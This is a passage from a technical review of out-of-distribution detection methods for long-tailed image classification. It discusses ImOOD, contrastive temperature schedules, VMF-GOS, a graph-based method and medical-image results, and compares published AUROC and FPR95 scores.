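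With $K$ equally frequent classes, $\gamma_y = 1/K$ and $\beta = 1$, so nothing changes. With ten classes whose frequencies fall steadily from 40.3% to 0.4%, and $\gamma_y$ still $1/10$, $\beta$ is about 0.25 when the classifier assigns an input to the largest class with probability 1, and about 25 when it does so for the smallest class. For an outlier that the network assigns to the largest class, the probability of being ordinary drops from 60% to 15%. For a member of the smallest class, that probability rises from 3% to 74%.

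If that member starts at 5%, the formula gives an impossible probability of 124%. The derivation assumes that balancing the classes leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged, which is generally false. If only the class frequencies change, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by $\beta$ rather than the probability, so 5% becomes 57%. Liu and colleagues avoid impossible values by letting the network learn $\gamma_y(x)$ and penalising it whenever the corrected probability exceeds one.

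They apply the correction during training. Let $g(x)$ be the detector's log-odds that an input is ordinary, and let $t$ be 1 for ordinary images and 0 for auxiliary outliers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}\bigl(g(x) - \Delta(x),\ t\bigr), \qquad \Delta(x) = \log\left[(\beta(x) - 1)\, e^{g(x)} + \beta(x)\right]$$

where BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. Subtracting $\Delta$ has the same effect as dividing the detector's probability by $\beta$. If a rare-class image has a probability of 50% and $\beta$ is 1.5, the loss treats it as having 33%, so the network must raise its score further. If an outlier has 50% and $\beta$ is 0.6, the loss treats it as having 83%, so the network must lower its score further. Once training ends, the detector no longer needs $\beta$.

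The correction adds nothing for outliers that resemble rare classes. Their $\beta$ is above one, which would make the loss penalize them less, so Liu and colleagues set $\Delta$ to zero for them. They designed the method for outliers that networks mistake for common classes, and most of the outliers they counted were of this kind.

On CIFAR10-LT, most of the gain comes from the learned factor $\gamma$. A plain detector has an AUROC of 90.1%. With a constant $\gamma$, which leaves only the correction for class frequencies, AUROC falls to 89.8%. It rises to 92.0% when the network learns one factor per class and to 92.2% when the factor also depends on the input. The theory doesn't fully explain this improvement, since $\gamma$ can absorb almost any difference between classes.

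Liu and colleagues also tried multiplying an existing detector's output by $\beta$ without retraining, but this raised AUROC to only 90.3% with a constant factor. One reason may be that a flat output gives a $\beta$ of about 6 in the ten-class example, so multiplying by $\beta$ makes an outlier with a flat output look more ordinary.

Adding ImOOD to PASCL raises AUROC from 68.0% to 74.7% on ImageNet-LT, but by less than two percentage points on CIFAR10-LT and less than one on CIFAR100-LT. Adding it to COCL raises AUROC by about 0.3 points on each CIFAR dataset. Liu and colleagues also found that the detector still treats rare and common classes unequally, though less than before.

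### Newer methods and their scores

Feng and colleagues refine the contrastive approach. The strength of the pull and push between features depends on a setting called the temperature, and a lower temperature makes both stronger. Earlier methods used one value throughout. The new method uses

$$\hat{\tau}_c = \tau\left[1 - \sqrt{\frac{e}{E}}\,\sqrt{\hat{n}_c}\right]$$

where $e$ is the current round of training, $E$ the total number of rounds, and $\hat{n}_c$ the size of class $c$ divided by the length of the vector of all class sizes. On CIFAR10-LT, the temperature would fall by 89% for the largest class by the end of training but by only 9% for the smallest. The change therefore mostly pushes outliers away from common classes.

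Feng and colleagues also choose their auxiliary outliers instead of drawing them at random. They sort candidates into three equal groups by whether the network rates them as similar to rare classes, to common classes or to neither. This ensures that training includes outliers similar to rare classes.

VMF-GOS needs no auxiliary images. It scales every feature vector to length one, estimates how tightly each class clusters around its mean direction, and generates artificial outliers in a ring just outside the cluster. With 128 features, the ring would lie only about 12–17% farther from the centre than a typical member. With five examples of a rare class, the method could easily underestimate the class's spread by that much, and it would then generate artificial outliers where genuine members lie.

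Udayangani and colleagues' graph method starts with a network that other researchers trained on a large image collection. It links each image to those with the most similar features, then combines the features of linked images. This adds information from similar images to the features of a rare-class image.

The table compares published scores. The first three columns of figures give AUROC, and the last two refer to CIFAR100-LT. A dash marks a missing figure.

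| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT | FPR95 | Accuracy, rare half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 72.3% | 61.0% | 53.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Outlier exposure | 89.8% | 72.9% | 66.3% | 68.9% | 18.0% |
| PASCL | 91.0% | 73.3% | 68.0% | 67.4% | 26.7% |
| Open-sampling | 91.9% | 74.4% | 68.0% | 78.2% | 23.3% |
| EAT | 92.9% | 75.5% | 69.8% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| COCL | 93.3% | 78.3% | 69.9% or 73.9% | 74.1% | 29.4% |
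| PASCL with ImOOD | 92.9% | 74.2% | 74.7% | 65.7% | – |
| COCL with ImOOD | 93.6% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 71.7% | – |
| VMF-GOS | 91.7% | 77.1% | – | 62.0% | – |
| Pre-trained network, plain confidence | 94.1% | 79.0% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 38.2% |
| Graph method | 97.4% | 85.1% | 74.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |

The two figures for COCL on ImageNet-LT come from different papers, and they differ by more than many of the improvements in the table. Some papers may also have computed their own FPR95 figures by the other definition, so the figures in that column may not be comparable.

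The graph method has the best CIFAR scores by a wide margin, but it depends on the pre-trained network. When Udayangani and colleagues used a network trained from scratch on CIFAR10-LT, adding the graph lowered AUROC from 89.8% to 84.3%. On the CIFAR sets, a pre-trained network with plain confidence beats every method trained from scratch. The pre-trained network was also trained on a version of ImageNet, the source of the Tiny ImageNet test outliers, although Udayangani and colleagues say they chose their networks to avoid such overlap.

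The graph links test images to one another, so it may also benefit from having thousands of outliers of the same kind in each test. An outlier that arrived on its own would have no similar outliers to link to.

Simpler methods can perform nearly as well on some tests. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, trained a network with logit adjustment and no outliers. They scaled all feature vectors to the same length and measured how far an input's features lay from the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. The scaling matters because rare classes had feature vectors 13–49% longer than common ones.

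These changes raised the AUROC of the distance score from 50% to 78% on CIFAR100-LT with the paper's own selection of outliers. The best of the more complex methods reached 83%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with outliers that resemble the known classes, the simple network reached only 63%, while PASCL's features with the same distance score reached 88%. Complex training therefore seems to matter more for such outliers.

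### Unfamiliar diseases and familiar photographs

Auxiliary outliers may help mainly because they resemble the test outliers. For ImageNet-LT, both come from the same larger collection, ImageNet-22k, though from different classes. Medical images provide a harder test. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) trained networks on images of retinas, skin lesions and bowel tissue, with the largest classes 50 times the size of the smallest. Their auxiliary outliers were everyday photographs from ImageNet.

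MARVEL combines three classifiers with a separate outlier detector. The first classifier keeps the preference for common classes, the second removes it, and the third favours rare classes. The table gives AUROC for the retinal images.

| Outliers | Outlier exposure | COCL | MARVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 92.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cross-sectional retinal scans | 89.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
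| Wide-angle retinal photographs | 49.8% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| Artificially damaged images | 68.8% | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| Retinal diseases left out of training | 53.6% | 53.2% | 59.9% |

All three methods are barely better than chance at recognising an unfamiliar disease, which is probably the case a doctor would most want the system to refer. MARVEL's FPR95 for these diseases is 91%. COCL and MARVEL detect nearly all of the cross-sectional scans, even though these look nothing like everyday photographs. An outlier therefore doesn't have to resemble the auxiliary outliers to be detected, as long as it differs clearly from the known classes. Training on everyday photographs doesn't seem to teach a network the fine differences between one retinal disease and another.

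Auxiliary outliers don't help every method either. In Peng, Chen and Gu's comparison on CIFAR10-LT, COCL's best AUROC was 90% with auxiliary outliers and 76% without them. PATT, a method that concentrates on rare classes, did better without them, with a best AUROC of 90% compared to 86%.

### Averages and missed outliers

MARVEL's average AUROC on the retinal images is 91.1%, but it is only 59.9% for unfamiliar diseases. The CIFAR averages can also mislead. On CIFAR100-LT, VMF-GOS averages 77.1% over six collections of outliers, against EAT's 75.5%. It leads only because of the house numbers collection, where it scores 98.4% against EAT's 83.1%. Over the other five collections, EAT leads by 73.9% to 72.8%.

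Udayangani and colleagues found that most outliers in their CIFAR100-LT graph lay among members of rare classes. In Liu and colleagues' counts, however, most missed outliers were assigned to common classes. The two findings are compatible because an outlier can have features similar to those of a rare class and still get a higher score for a common class.

MARVEL could assign an outlier it fails to reject to either a common or a rare class. Suppose there are two known classes with frequencies of 50 to 1, and an outlier's features favor neither. If the three classifiers have learned their tasks perfectly, they give the common class probabilities of 98%, 50% and 2%. The average is 50%, so a slight resemblance to either class would decide the label. Anudeep and Sundaresan did not count how often missed outliers received each diagnosis in any of their eight experiments.
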